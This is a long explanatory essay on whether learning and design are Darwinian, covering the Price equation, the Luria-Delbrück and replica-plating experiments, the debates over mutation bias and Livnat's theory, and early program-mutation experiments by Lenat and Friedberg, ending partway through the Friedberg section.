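# Is All Learning Darwinian? Gene Mutation, Thought and Evolution as a Model for AI

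## The claim that all learning and design is Darwinian

Universal Darwinism is the view that variation, selection and inheritance explain adaptation everywhere, not only in living things. Charles Darwin proposed in 1859 that species come to fit their surroundings because their members differ, pass on some of their differences, and leave unequal numbers of offspring. Universal Darwinists find the same process in antibody production, animal learning, science, technology and computer programs. Critics accept Darwin's account of species but dispute its extension to these other cases. They argue that a person solving a problem usually has some idea of what will work before trying anything, whereas genetic mutation is not guided by what will work.

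The dispute bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because evolution produced brains without needing any understanding of how they work, so it seems a programmer could copy the process. But Douglas Lenat, whose program EURISKO searched for new rules of thumb, came to argue that knowledge has to guide mutation. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected to using evolution as the model for machine intelligence at all.

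### Drexler's ladder from molecules to minds

The engineer K. Eric Drexler gave an unusually complete version of the claim in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a nanotechnology book mainly about molecular machines that would build objects atom by atom. To forecast where such machines might lead, Drexler looked for principles of change that had held for molecules, animals and tools alike, and settled on variation and selection.

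The first example is evolution in a test tube. The biochemist Sol Spiegelman mixed a protein that copies a virus's RNA (a chain molecule that, like DNA, carries genetic information) with RNA strands and loose subunits. The protein copies the strands it meets and sometimes makes mistakes, adding, dropping or swapping a subunit. Some of the altered strands copy faster than others. If one kind replicates 10 percent faster, it doubles 110 times while the others double 100 times, and the ten extra doublings make it about a thousand times as numerous. When the subunits run out, the experimenter moves a sample to a fresh tube, where the faster-copying strands start out more numerous. Drexler reports that whatever strand goes in first, one molecule of 220 subunits eventually crowds out the rest. If the experimenter adds an enzyme that cuts RNA at certain exposed sequences, a different molecule comes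 to dominate. It copies more slowly, but it folds in a way that nobody designed and that covers its vulnerable sequences.

At higher levels, selection acts on behavior and ideas rather than molecules. A bacterium swims in one direction, tumbles, and sets off in another, and it swims for longer between tumbles when conditions are improving. A flatworm in a simple maze tries different turns and comes to repeat the ones that were rewarded. Human minds select among ideas, then among the standards they use to judge ideas, and finally among goals. Drexler compares those standards to an immune system. The oldest standard is to believe the old and reject the new, which protects tested customs but also nonsense, and Drexler reads much of the history of philosophy and science as a search for better rules.

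Drexler argues that engineering is Darwinian too, even when engineers calculate before they build. They propose a design, simulate it, criticise it and redesign it, so that the failures happen on paper. Drexler adopts the economist Herbert Simon's description of design as generating alternatives and then testing them, and adds: "Generation and testing of alternatives is synonymous with variation and selection."

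The argument depends heavily on that sentence, and this is its weakest point. In Spiegelman's tubes, a successful strand makes more strands. When Thomas Edison carbonised paper, bamboo and spider webs in search of a lamp filament (one of Drexler's examples), no filament produced another. The bacterium's good direction doesn't produce copies of itself either. In every example something varies and something is kept, but the way it is kept differs. Drexler also credits most engineering advances to "enlightened trial and error", and the critics ask how much those advances depend on the "enlightened" part.

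### Selection does not cause mutation

A mutation arises through damage to DNA or an error in copying it, and selection acts only afterwards, as its bearers do well or badly. The claim is easily misread as saying that selection produces the mutations a species needs. Hugo de Vries, the biologist who gave "mutation" its modern sense, concluded that natural selection is only a sieve, which removes the unfit and has nothing to do with the single steps of evolution.

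Selection amplifies as well as filters, though, so the sieve is a poor picture of it, as the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith explains in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*. If a genetic background, X, has everything needed for an eye except one last mutation, selection cannot cause that mutation, but it can make X common and so increase the number of births in which the mutation would complete an eye. If the chance is one in a million per birth, the mutation would take about ten thousand generations to appear in a population with a hundred births a generation to carriers of X. A population with ten million such births would produce an average of ten new mutants every generation. This amplification gives selection a part in the origin of new things, because mutation alone would almost never make an eye.

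The claim about thought has the same form. Rejecting a bad theory does not give anyone a better one, but a scientist who keeps a promising half-idea and works on it changes where the next idea starts. Universal Darwinists hold that variation and selection together produce adaptation in both genes and ideas, so a critic has to show that this combination is absent or contributes nothing to adaptation.

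### A short history of the idea

The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain may have been the first to apply Darwin's view to human thought, in the nineteenth century. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that animals learn by behaving haphazardly, with the successful behaviour persisting, an idea that B. F. Skinner later developed. Karl Popper described science as conjecture and refutation. The psychologist Donald Campbell turned such cases into a general theory in a 1960 article on creative thought. He called the process "blind variation and selective retention" and claimed that it is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge".

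Daniel Dennett took up the idea in philosophy in the 1970s and later described natural selection as an algorithm, a procedure that works in any material that allows its steps. The name "universal Darwinism" comes from a 1983 essay by the biologist Richard Dawkins, though his thesis was only about life. As Nathalie Gontier recounts in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, Dawkins argued that life anywhere in the universe would need a Darwinian explanation, because only cumulative selection can account for complex adaptation. Drexler borrowed two words that Dawkins had introduced before that essay: "replicator", for anything that is copied, and "meme", for a replicating unit of culture such as a tune or a way of making pots.

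Gary Cziko made the boldest form of the claim in *Without Miracles* (1995), conjecturing that all growth of knowledge is due to cumulative blind variation and selection. Cziko sorts explanations of how things come to fit their environment into three groups. Providential theories credit a designer. Instructionist theories hold that the environment impresses its form directly on whatever comes to fit it. Selectionist theories hold that many forms arise and the environment eliminates most of them. Cziko argues that selectionist theories have displaced the others in field after field, with immunology as the main example. Biologists once thought that an invading microbe stamped its shape on the antibody, but they then found that the body makes many antibodies beforehand and multiplies the cells whose antibodies happen to bind to the microbe.

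Yet Cziko also gives clear examples of instruction. A locksmith can push a blank key into a lock, read the marks the lock leaves on the brass, and file the key to match. In the chapter *Universal Selection Theory*, Cziko concedes that Campbell "does go too far" in insisting that every mechanism that produces fit must currently work by selection, and falls back on two defences. The first is that any mechanism able to instruct must itself have come from earlier selection. The second is that Campbell is right about knowledge that is "emergent". Cziko describes emergent properties as those that nobody can initially predict from the building blocks, but if new knowledge means knowledge that nobody could have predicted, it arises blindly by definition. Cziko sees the danger of tautology in some of Campbell's wording, but the second defence also comes close to tautology.

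Godfrey-Smith makes a more useful distinction, between strong and moderate universal Darwinism. On the strong view, some process of variation and selection produces every adaptive change. The moderate view, which Godfrey-Smith thinks is closer to what Dawkins had in mind, requires variation and selection at some stage, but allows them to build a machine that then improves things in another way. The brain is the obvious candidate for such a machine, since people can reason and plan, at least some of the time, without testing an idea at every step. The moderate view is much easier to defend, but it explains little about how thinking works, because it would be true even of a planner who never used trial and error, as long as their brain had evolved.

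### Three strengths of the claim

People who call thought or technology Darwinian may be making claims of very different strength, and an argument for the weakest does not establish the strongest.

Some writers offer a loose analogy in which ideas "compete", firms "survive" and computers come in "generations". Drexler argues that hardware evolves, citing engineers' talk of generations and hybrids, but engineers could use these words just as naturally if every improvement came from careful calculation.

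A more serious claim is that two processes share an abstract pattern. To support it, a writer has to name the population, say what counts as a copy, and show that variants with some property leave more copies than the rest. The details may be quite different (neurons in one case, DNA in the other), but whatever follows from the pattern alone will hold in both. Campbell, Dennett and Cziko mostly need this version of the claim.

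The strongest claim is that learning and design work by literally the same mechanism as biological evolution, in which things reproduce with undirected copying errors and spread by out-reproducing their rivals. Spiegelman's RNA evolves this way, though it isn't alive. Only experiments can show whether anything in a brain does too, because a shared vocabulary or equation doesn't establish a shared mechanism. Gontier describes a long dispute over this point between those who seek one formula for all evolutionary processes and those who think such formulas give only descriptive analogies.

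### Variation, heredity, selection and blindness

The usual starting point is the geneticist Richard Lewontin's summary of three conditions for evolution by natural selection. The first is variation, which means that the members of a population differ. The second is heredity, which means that new variants resemble their parents at least slightly more than they resemble unrelated members. The third is that variants differ in fitness, the relative number of copies they leave. Selection is the change in the population that results from these differences in fitness. In engineering, "fitness" usually means the score that decides which candidates are kept, whereas an organism has no score apart from what happens to it and its descendants.

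If fitness is the actual number of copies, it depends partly on luck, since a well-built animal may be struck by lightning before it reproduces. Many philosophers therefore treat fitness as the expected number of offspring. An organism with an equal chance of having no offspring or ten has a fitness of five. The choice between these measures makes little difference in most of the disputed cases.

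Lewontin's conditions do not require variation to be blind. As Godfrey-Smith notes, selection can act on variants that are already biased towards being useful. Blindness matters to the argument because it affects how much of an adaptation can be attributed to selection. If the process that produces the variants already favours those that will succeed, part of the adaptation comes from that process rather than from selection.

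Variation is blind when the process that produces it takes no account of which variants will succeed. It need not be random. A thief who tries every code on a stolen bank card in order, from 0000 upwards, is searching blindly but not randomly. Throws of a die loaded towards six are also blind if six is no more likely than any other number to win the game. Heylighen (1991), in *The Principle of Blind Variation*, extends the point to fully deterministic systems, because if such a system is complex enough, nobody can tell which stable state it will reach without following it there step by step. A critic who shows that mutations are more common at some places in the genome than at others has therefore not shown that they are guided. Nor has a defender who finds chance in human thinking shown that the thinking is blind, because a chess player may choose at random between two good moves after ruling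 out thirty bad ones.

Heylighen, following Campbell, admits that people rarely try things at random, because they use what they already know to rule options out. He traces this knowledge, and all foresight, to the remembered results of earlier trials. He presents this as a postulate and supports it with Ockham's razor, arguing that foreknowledge with no such history would need some further explanation, such as a designer. This is a reasonable bet about where knowledge ultimately comes from. But accepting that a person's present search is not blind concedes most of what the critic claimed.

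### One-off and cumulative selection

Generate and test means producing candidate solutions and checking each against a criterion, with or without inheritance. In Cziko's simplest example, a person at a locked door tries ten keys one by one. If none fits, they can't open the door, because the procedure doesn't make new keys. The bank-card thief similarly has 10,000 codes to try. A wrong code gives no information about the right one, so the thief learns only not to try it again.

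Now suppose the machine were badly made and lit a lamp for each correct digit. The thief could keep the correct digits and vary the others, and would need at most forty tries. This is cumulative selection, in which each round starts from what the last one kept. The gain depends on the problem as much as on the method, because there have to be partial successes to keep. Cziko's example of a problem that has them is a farmer looking for the best amount of fertiliser, who can take a better harvest at one dose as a reason to try a dose nearby. On a problem with two peaks, the same policy can leave the searcher stuck on the lower one, where only a jump to somewhere untried will help.

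Accumulation also separates Darwin from some much older writers. Empedocles and Lucretius imagined an early age in which all sorts of creatures appeared and the monsters died out. Their accounts included variation and selection, but only a single round, in which selection can keep only what chance has already assembled.

Improvements can accumulate whether or not the things being improved reproduce. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes cases in which successful variants spread by making more of themselves from cases in which a central mechanism retains them. In trial-and-error learning, something in the brain registers the good result of a behaviour and generates similar behaviour later, but the behaviour itself does not produce further behaviours.

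### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist turned evolutionary theorist, wanted a theory general enough to cover all of this. Price (1995), in *The Nature of Selection*, a manuscript from about 1971 that appeared only after his death, called for one model of chemical, sociological, genetical and every other kind of selection. He had already found what is now its usual starting point, an equation that splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to changes in transmission:

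change in mean z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is any numerical trait, such as height. Each parent has a fitness w, scaled so that the average over all parents is 1, and Δz is the difference between that parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring. E is the average over parents, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring.

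*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) gives the full derivation. A parent's offspring have the trait z + Δz and count in proportion to w, so the new mean is E(wz) + E(w Δz). Subtracting the old mean, E(z), gives E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz). Because E(w) = 1, E(wz) − E(z) equals E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the definition of Cov(w, z).

Take a population in which half the members have trait 0 and half have trait 1, with fitness 0.8 and 1.2. The mean trait is 0.5. If copying is faithful, Δz is zero for everyone and only the covariance counts:

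Cov(w, z) = (½ × 0.8 × 0) + (½ × 1.2 × 1) − 0.5 = 0.1

The mean rises to 0.6. Now let the copies of the fitter type come out slightly worse than their parents, at 0.8 instead of 1. The selection term is still 0.1, but the transmission term is no longer zero:

E(w Δz) = ½ × 1.2 × (−0.2) = −0.12

The total change is −0.02, so the mean falls to 0.48 even though selection favoured the trait as strongly as before. A loss of one sixth per copy would have cancelled selection exactly. Lewontin's conditions therefore do not guarantee change, because a population can have variation, imperfect inheritance and differences in fitness while its mean stays the same.

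The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it predicts nothing and is not evidence for universal Darwinism. The economist Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's explanation that his side will win by scoring more goals than the other. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that a child learning the game needs to be told just that. He thinks the equation is valuable because it defines selection. Anyone who uses it has to specify the units, the population they belong to, the trait in question, and what serves as fitness. Fitness must also be an actual growth factor, the ratio of a unit's share afterwards to its share before, so most covariances have nothing to do with selection.

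The Price equation assumes that every offspring has exactly one parent, which is awkward for ideas. Biologists can get round this for sexual species by counting successful eggs and sperm instead of whole animals, but there is no obvious equivalent for a theory that draws on half a dozen earlier ones. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2025), which aims to loosen the equation's assumptions, lists attempts to apply similar splits to cultural change, changes in the brain and learning from reward, and notes that such assumptions still limit the equation's scope.

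Even so, the two terms help clarify whether an improvement comes from selection or transmission. Suppose an engineer has one design, thinks about it overnight and replaces it with a better one. There is one parent and one offspring, fitness is 1, and the covariance is zero, so all the improvement is in the transmission term. A universal Darwinist will answer that the engineer considered and dropped a dozen variants during the night, and that selection reappears if we count those. The equation permits this, since the transmission term can often be split again into selection and transmission at a lower level. But someone has to show that the dozen variants existed. If the engineer instead calculated that a beam was too thin and thickened it, there may have been no variants to select among at a lower level.

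### Four questions for every case

Godfrey-Smith stresses that being Darwinian is a matter of degree. A single organism can illustrate more than one degree. A bacterium's genes produce copies that inherit their features, whereas the bacterium keeps some swimming directions and abandons others without any such copying. A verdict on "learning" or "design" as a whole would hide these differences, so it is better to ask the same four questions about each process separately.

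- Are there copies that inherit? New variants have to resemble particular earlier ones, closely enough for an advantage to carry over.
- Are the variants blind? What matters is whether their source favours the ones that will succeed, and chance may or may not come into it.
- Does selection do the adaptive work? Some or all of the improvement may instead happen in the passage from one version to the next, as it does when the engineer thickens the beam.
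- Does it accumulate? Each round should build on what the last one kept, as the thief could with the lamps and could not without them.

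## Whether gene mutation is random

Biologists who call mutation random mean that mutations occur regardless of their effects, not that all mutations are equally likely. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, define a random mutation as one that arises through chemical mechanisms that its functional consequences do not directly influence.

Chemistry makes some mutations much more common than others. DNA is a chain of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T, and a C that carries a tag called a methyl group readily turns into a T. These mutations are still blind, like throws of a loaded die, because the bias doesn't depend on whether they help the organism.

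### The fluctuation test

When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, the cloudy liquid clears within hours as the cells burst. It often turns cloudy again because a few resistant cells survive and multiply, and their descendants stay resistant. In the 1920s Félix d'Herelle and many others believed that the virus induced this resistance. Macfarlane Burnet and others thought that the resistance arose earlier by mutation, and that the virus only killed the cells that lacked it.

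Direct observation could not show whether bacteria became resistant to a virus by chance before exposure or because of it. The only way to find a resistant cell was to expose it to the virus, and a survivor's descendants would be resistant in either case. Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of bacteria from virus sensitivity to virus resistance*, found an indirect test. Luria had the idea at a faculty dance, when a colleague he was teasing for losing money at a slot machine hit the jackpot.

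If the virus causes resistance, and each bacterium has the same small chance of acquiring it on contact, then the survivors are a random sample of the culture. Across similar cultures, the number of survivors should follow a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. In this distribution, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. With a mean of ten survivors, nearly all cultures should have between four and sixteen.

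Now suppose resistance comes from mutations that happen while the culture is growing. Each mutant passes its resistance to its descendants, so the number of survivors depends on how early the mutation happened. In a culture that doubles ten times, a cell that mutates with two doublings to go leaves 4 resistant cells, and one that mutates with all ten to go leaves 1,024. Most cultures should therefore have few survivors or none, and an occasional one should have a very large number.

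Max Delbrück worked out how large the variance should be. Let N be the final number of bacteria and a the chance of mutation per bacterium per unit of time, with time measured so that a culture grows by a factor of e^t in time t. At a time τ before the count, the culture had Ne^(−τ) bacteria, so mutations were arising at a rate of aNe^(−τ). By the count, each had produced e^τ resistant cells. The product of the two is aN for every τ, because earlier mutations are rarer but leave proportionately larger families.

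In the variance the two effects don't cancel. The number of mutations follows a Poisson distribution, so its variance is also aNe^(−τ), but multiplying a quantity by e^τ multiplies its variance by e^(2τ). The result is aNe^τ, which grows with τ. Summing over the whole period of growth gives:

mean = aNt

variance = aN(e^t − 1)

After ten doublings, e^t is 1,024 and t is about 6.9, so the variance is about 148 times the mean. Luria's cultures doubled more times than that. But mutations in the first few generations are so improbable that a limited set of cultures will usually have none, and Luria and Delbrück left those generations out when they calculated what to expect.

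Luria started each culture of *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, with 50 to 500 cells. When growth had stopped he spread samples (in one experiment, the whole culture) on plates covered with virus and counted the colonies that appeared. As a control, he also took ten samples from a single culture, where only the luck of sampling could make the counts differ. These are some of the results:

| What Luria compared | Mean number of resistant colonies | Variance |
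|---|---|---|
| 10 samples from one culture | 16.7 | 15 |
| 10 samples from one culture | 51.4 | 27 |
| 10 samples from one culture | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 8 separate cultures | 23.8 | 84 |
| 20 separate cultures | 11.35 | 694 |
| 87 separate cultures | 28.6 | 6,431 |
| 100 separate cultures | 10.12 | 6,270 |

In the set of twenty cultures, eleven gave no resistant colonies and one gave 107. Across all ten sets of separate cultures, the variance ranged from about 3.5 to 620 times the mean. In all but one set, the spread was even wider than Delbrück's theory predicted. Luria and Delbrück attributed this partly to occasional mutations that happened unusually early.

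The cultures without survivors also gave an estimate of the mutation rate. If the average culture has m mutations, the share with none should be e^(−m). In the set of 87 cultures, 29 had no resistant bacteria, which makes m about 1.1. With 240 million bacteria per culture, that comes to roughly three mutations per billion cell divisions.

A large variance shows that many mutations came before the virus did. It can't rule out that the virus induced a few more.

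### Resistant bacteria that had never met the virus

Lederberg and Lederberg (1952), in *Replica plating and indirect selection of bacterial mutants*, gave a more direct demonstration. They grew a film of bacteria on a plain plate, pressed a piece of velveteen onto it, and then onto several plates coated with virus. The fabric transferred the cells without changing their arrangement. If contact with the virus caused resistance, resistant colonies should have appeared in unrelated places on different virus-coated plates. In several experiments at least half of them, and often nearly all, appeared in matching places, so families of resistant cells must already have been growing at those spots on the plain plate.

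The Lederbergs then went back to the plain plate, took bacteria from one of those spots, grew them in broth and repeated the procedure. Each round raised the proportion of resistant cells about a hundredfold. After about four rounds they had a pure resistant strain, although neither those cells nor their ancestors had ever been exposed to the virus. They did this twice and grew both strains for about 100 more generations. They then tested 886 colonies from one strain and 447 from the other, and all were resistant. The method also worked for resistance to the antibiotic streptomycin, but this resistance is much rarer and took six rounds to isolate.

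Here the Darwinian account fits completely. The variants inherit, their source takes no account of the virus, and selection does all the adaptive work.

Luria and Delbrück claimed this only for the virus and bacterium they studied, and they were right to be careful. About half of bacteria have a defence system called CRISPR, which can store a piece of an invading virus's DNA in the bacterium's own genome. The cell uses the stored piece to recognise the virus, and its descendants inherit that piece. Here the virus causes the useful change, so the process is very close to Lamarckian inheritance, the passing on of improvements acquired during a lifetime. As Greenspan and Kukan point out, Luria's strain had no working CRISPR system, and the results might have been much harder to interpret with a different strain. CRISPR is the clearest exception to blind variation in this section. It is compatible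 with the moderate view of universal Darwinism, which holds that selection can build a machine that then adapts by other means, but not with the strong view.

### Mutation under starvation

A virus kills sensitive cells too quickly for them to mutate in response, but starvation is slower. In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues reported experiments in which starving *E. coli* seemed to produce mutations when they needed them. The only food on the plate was lactose, a sugar the bacteria could not digest. In the best-studied version, which Cairns refined with Patricia Foster, they cannot digest it because a gene's reading frame has shifted. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, so one extra or missing letter garbles everything after it. A second insertion or deletion nearby can restore the reading frame.

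Repaired cells kept appearing for days after plating. *Death and population dynamics affect mutation rate estimates and evolvability under stress* describes their rate and timing as seemingly incompatible with the selection of mutants that already existed. Cairns's group also found only the useful mutations, and speculated that lactose was directly causing mutations in the lactose gene. Koonin and Wolf (2009), in *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?*, call that speculation bold and report that later work, some of it by Cairns and Foster, showed it was wrong.

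Biologists have two main explanations. In the first, starvation triggers a stress response in which the cell repairs broken DNA with an enzyme that makes many copying errors. In the second, the faulty gene still works a little, so a cell that happens to have extra copies of it can grow slowly, and each extra copy is another place where a mutation could repair the gene. Researchers still disagree about how much each contributes. But both explanations involve random mutations, and useless mutations also occur, though an experimenter who counts only the colonies that grow on lactose will easily miss them.

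*Mutability and Importance of a Hypermutable Cell Subpopulation that Produces Stress-Induced Mutants* reports that some of the repaired cells carried additional mutations elsewhere in the genome, a sign that they came from a subpopulation that was mutating heavily. The repairs in these cells were of the same distinctive kinds as those in most other repaired cells. The paper concludes that the subpopulation produced most of the repaired cells, whereas two groups of modellers had estimated its share at about 10 percent.

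An organism's needs can affect how often mutations occur without determining which ones occur. A starving cell mutates more, much as a swimming bacterium tumbles more often when conditions stop improving, but neither the mutations nor the tumbles are directed towards finding food. Mutation can also be concentrated in particular genes without favouring helpful changes, as when immune cells rapidly mutate their antibody genes.

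### Do important genes mutate less?

Monroe, Srikant and colleagues (2022), in *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana*, claimed that in a small flowering plant, mutations arise less often where they would do the most harm. This is hard to test in wild populations, because selection has already removed many harmful mutations, so they used plants grown under conditions in which selection hardly acts. In 107 lines, each of 24 generations had come from a single randomly chosen seed, so almost any mutation that did not kill or sterilise the plant could persist. They also studied mutations in 400 newly established lines and in the tissues of individual plants.

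Monroe and colleagues reported 58 percent fewer mutations inside genes than in the DNA between them, and 37 percent fewer in essential genes. They propose that certain chemical marks on the proteins around which DNA is wound attract repair enzymes, and that these marks are common on essential genes. Selection would not favour a tendency to protect a single gene, because the advantage would be too small, but a tendency to repair all DNA with a common mark could protect many genes at once. They compare the result to dice that seldom roll low numbers.

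The data may not support any of this. *Re-evaluating evidence for adaptive mutation rate variation* (Wang, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared 4,322 of the reported mutations with the output of a conventional analysis, and only 160 (3.7 percent) matched. Sequencing machines tend to misread letters near a run of As or Ts, and more than half of the doubtful mutations were within five letters of such a run. The coding parts of genes have fewer of these runs, so misreadings alone would make them look protected from mutation. When Wang and colleagues simulated two million errors of this kind, they got almost exactly the dip in mutations that Monroe and colleagues had found around genes.

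They also repeated the comparison of essential and other genes with filtered data and found no significant difference. In the most reliable dataset, essential genes had the highest mutation rate in their coding sequence. Transposable elements, stretches of DNA that can move or copy themselves to new places, mutate about four times as often as other DNA between genes. The plant silences them with methyl groups, which make the letter C more likely to mutate. Because these elements are rare inside genes, genes would look protected from mutation even if nothing protects them.

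The original study also argued from genetic differences among wild plants, but *Population Genetic Considerations Regarding Evidence for Biased Mutation Rates in Arabidopsis thaliana* (Charlesworth and Jensen, 2022) showed that ordinary selection against harmful mutations can produce the same pattern. Monroe, Srikant and colleagues corrected their paper in *Author Correction* (2023), published on the day Wang's criticism appeared. According to the review *Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria*, they maintain that the finding is genuine.

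If the study is right, mutation in this plant is not fully blind, because it favours harmless variants over harmful ones. But a lower mutation rate in essential genes would mostly reduce the damage that selection has to remove. It would not produce the change that a plant needs in a drought. So few of the mutations have been confirmed that the study is weak evidence even for this limited departure from blindness.

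### How often the sickle-cell mutation arises

Adi Livnat's laboratory at the University of Haifa has measured how often one useful mutation, the sickle-cell mutation, arises. Textbooks use it as a standard example of random mutation followed by selection. The mutation changes an A to a T in HBB, a gene for part of haemoglobin. One copy gives substantial protection against severe malaria, and two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia. The usual explanation for why the mutation is common in Africa is that malaria is common there too.

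A child has only a few dozen new mutations, so comparing children with their parents would almost never reveal this one. Melamed, Nov and colleagues (2022), in *De novo mutation rates at the single-mutation resolution*, looked for it in sperm instead. They treated the DNA with an enzyme that cuts the normal sequence at this spot but leaves the mutants whole. They then attached a random barcode of DNA to each remaining fragment and read many copies of it, so that they could detect an error in one copy by comparing it with the others. They examined more than half a billion gene fragments, in seven samples from African men and four from European men. For comparison, they did the same with HBD, a related gene with an identical sequence at this spot but no known role in protecting against malaria.

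The mutation appeared nine times in HBB in the African samples, and nowhere else. Its rate there was about 35 times the rate expected from the genome-wide average for A-to-T changes.

The nine mutations may not be nine separate events, however. All nine came from three samples, and a mutation early in sperm production leaves many copies, as an early mutation does in one of Luria's cultures. Melamed and colleagues therefore counted samples instead of mutations. The mutation appeared in HBB in three of the seven African samples and in none of the fifteen other tests. If the three positive results had fallen at random, the probability of this would be about 2 percent. But Melamed and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show whether the gene or the population made the difference. For HBB alone, three positive results scattered at random over the eleven samples would all fall in African samples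 about one time in five.

Another result in the same paper makes it less likely that a mutation's usefulness affects how often it arises. The most frequent deletion in HBB, Hb-Leiden, removes three letters and arose about four times as often as the sickle-cell mutation across all the samples. It appeared in both Africans and Europeans, and the paper does not report that it protects against malaria.

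Melamed, Shemer and colleagues (2025) report the latest measurement in *De novo rates of a Trypanosoma-resistant mutation in two human populations*. They studied a change from A to G in another gene, APOL1. The mutation protects against African sleeping sickness, but people with two copies have a much higher risk of chronic kidney disease. Of all the mutations the method could detect in that region, this one arose most often, and it was significantly more frequent in Africans than in Europeans.

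A second case makes coincidence less likely, but two cases are still very few. Mutation rates vary so much from site to site that some useful mutations are bound to have high rates. Commenters on the Peaceful Science forum raised this objection to the 2025 study and suggested that a fair test would also look for useful mutations with low rates and harmful ones with high rates. Livnat's group chose both of its mutations because they were already known to be useful and common in Africa. To show that useful mutations tend to have higher mutation rates, researchers would have to list useful and harmful mutations before measuring any of them.

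### Livnat's theory of non-accidental mutation

Livnat had predicted the sickle-cell result from a general theory. *Simplification, innateness, and the absorption of meaning from context* (Livnat, 2016) argues that the mutations behind adaptive evolution arise through evolved mechanisms in the germ cells, which give rise to sperm and eggs, and not by accident. In this theory, the mechanisms combine information from many places in the genome and write the result into one place. They cannot sense what the animal needs, so the theory is not Lamarckian. Selection still determines which animals reproduce, and therefore which combinations of genes the mechanisms can work on.

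Livnat's main molecular example involves two genes, TRIM5 and CypA. TRIM5 makes a protein that disables certain viruses, and CypA makes one that binds to the shells of some of the same viruses. In at least two separate lineages of monkeys and apes, a copy of CypA has landed inside TRIM5, and the fused gene appears to give strong protection. It would be a remarkable coincidence if this had happened twice by accident. Livnat suggests that the two genes were already working together, so cells switched them on at the same time, in the germ cells as well as the rest of the body. The DNA at both places would then have been open at once, making it easier for a copy of one gene to land in the other. He compares this to Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together.

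On this theory, an interaction between separate parts becomes a single, simpler part. Livnat finds the same pattern in behaviour. A female shelduck runs at neighbouring birds, takes fright, runs back to her mate and threatens the neighbours over her shoulder. A female mallard stays beside the drake and makes the backward threat as a fixed movement, even if that turns her head away from the neighbours. Livnat thinks that parts simplified in this way fit together easily in new combinations, and that evolutionary novelty comes from these combinations.

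A similar idea might explain the high rates in human sperm. Cells sometimes edit the RNA copy of a gene so that an A reads as a G. If this editing also made the same change more likely in the DNA, mutation would gradually make the edit permanent. The APOL1 mutation fits this idea because it changes an A to a G, but its high rate doesn't show that editing caused it. Melamed and colleagues do not commit to a mechanism for the sickle-cell mutation.

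If Livnat is right, mutations don't depend on what will be useful in the future, but they tend to build on combinations that have already worked. This makes them more likely to help than random changes. Lenat went further, hypothesizing that DNA contains heuristics (rules of thumb) that guide its own mutation. Livnat's theory lacks a demonstrated mechanism. The repeated gene fusion is suggestive, but the explanation for it is a hypothesis, and the sperm counts show differences in rate without establishing their cause.

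### Random changes in DNA, structured changes in bodies

In *Intelligent design without a creator?* (2017), the computer scientist Richard Watson reaches a related conclusion without questioning that mutations are random. An organism's genes switch one another on and off, and these connections determine what a mutation does to the body. In Watson's example, a mutation can make a limb longer or shorter, but it can also change whether the forelimbs and hindlimbs vary separately or together. If they vary separately, an animal can become taller only through several mutations, and it may be lopsided and worse off in between. If one growth signal controls all the limbs, a single mutation can produce a taller animal with matching legs.

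As a rough calculation, suppose each leg is equally likely to become longer or shorter. All four then become longer one time in sixteen if they vary independently, but one time in two if they vary together.

The connections between genes also evolve. Where matching legs have been an advantage, animals whose genes link the lengths of their legs leave more offspring, and the link spreads. Watson argues from computer models that this process has the same learning capabilities as a neural network, a program that learns by changing the strength of the connections between simple units. Training changes those connections in the direction that increases reward, and selection changes the connections between genes in the direction that increases fitness. In both cases past experience shapes the response to new problems, which Watson considers an inevitable result of random variation and selection acting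 on connections. The process requires no foresight, but it helps only when new problems resemble old ones, since an animal whose leg lengths are linked will find it harder to evolve the long hind legs of a kangaroo.

On this account, variation is blind in the DNA but only partly blind in the body. The animal's development favours matching legs, which are more likely to succeed than mismatched ones, but it does not favour longer legs over shorter ones when the animal needs longer legs. In terms of the Price equation, if mutations lengthen and shorten legs equally often, they add nothing to average height through transmission. They widen the range of workable bodies on which selection acts, and the increase in height still comes from selection.

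## Lenat's argument that mutation must be guided by knowledge

A program can be mutated much like a gene, by changing a few of its instructions at random and keeping the result if it works better. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford University, knew that earlier attempts to do this had achieved very little. He doubted that random mutation could have produced human beings either, and conjectured that DNA has come to contain knowledge about which mutations are worth trying. He developed the idea in drafts of *The Plausible Mutation of DNA* in 1978 and in a 1980 report. In October 1978 he sent the idea to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, co-author of the velveteen experiment on resistant bacteria, and asked whether he should find a collaborator or wait some years for more data.

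### Programs that mutated at random

Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, ran the earliest of the experiments Lenat relied on. In the summer of 1957 he used an IBM 704 to simulate a very simple computer called Herman, whose programs were 64 instructions long. The system's "teacher" checked Herman's answers, and its "learner" altered the program. As Friedberg described it, the learner tries many programs and, for each position, chooses the instruction that has most often been associated with success.

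One task was to add two one-bit numbers (each 0 or 1). In Lenat's account this took hundreds of thousands of generations, and writing a fresh random program each time worked better than gradually improving an old one. *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959) likewise reports several hundred thousand errors before the first success on one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could imagine. If a random program has one chance in 300,000 of doing each of two tasks, it has one chance in 90 billion of doing both. The paper estimates that such a double task might take a million computer hours. In *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* (1958), the Harvard Crimson quotes Friedberg modestly comparing his progress to that of a man who, on the way to discovering radio, had found that paper sticks to a comb.

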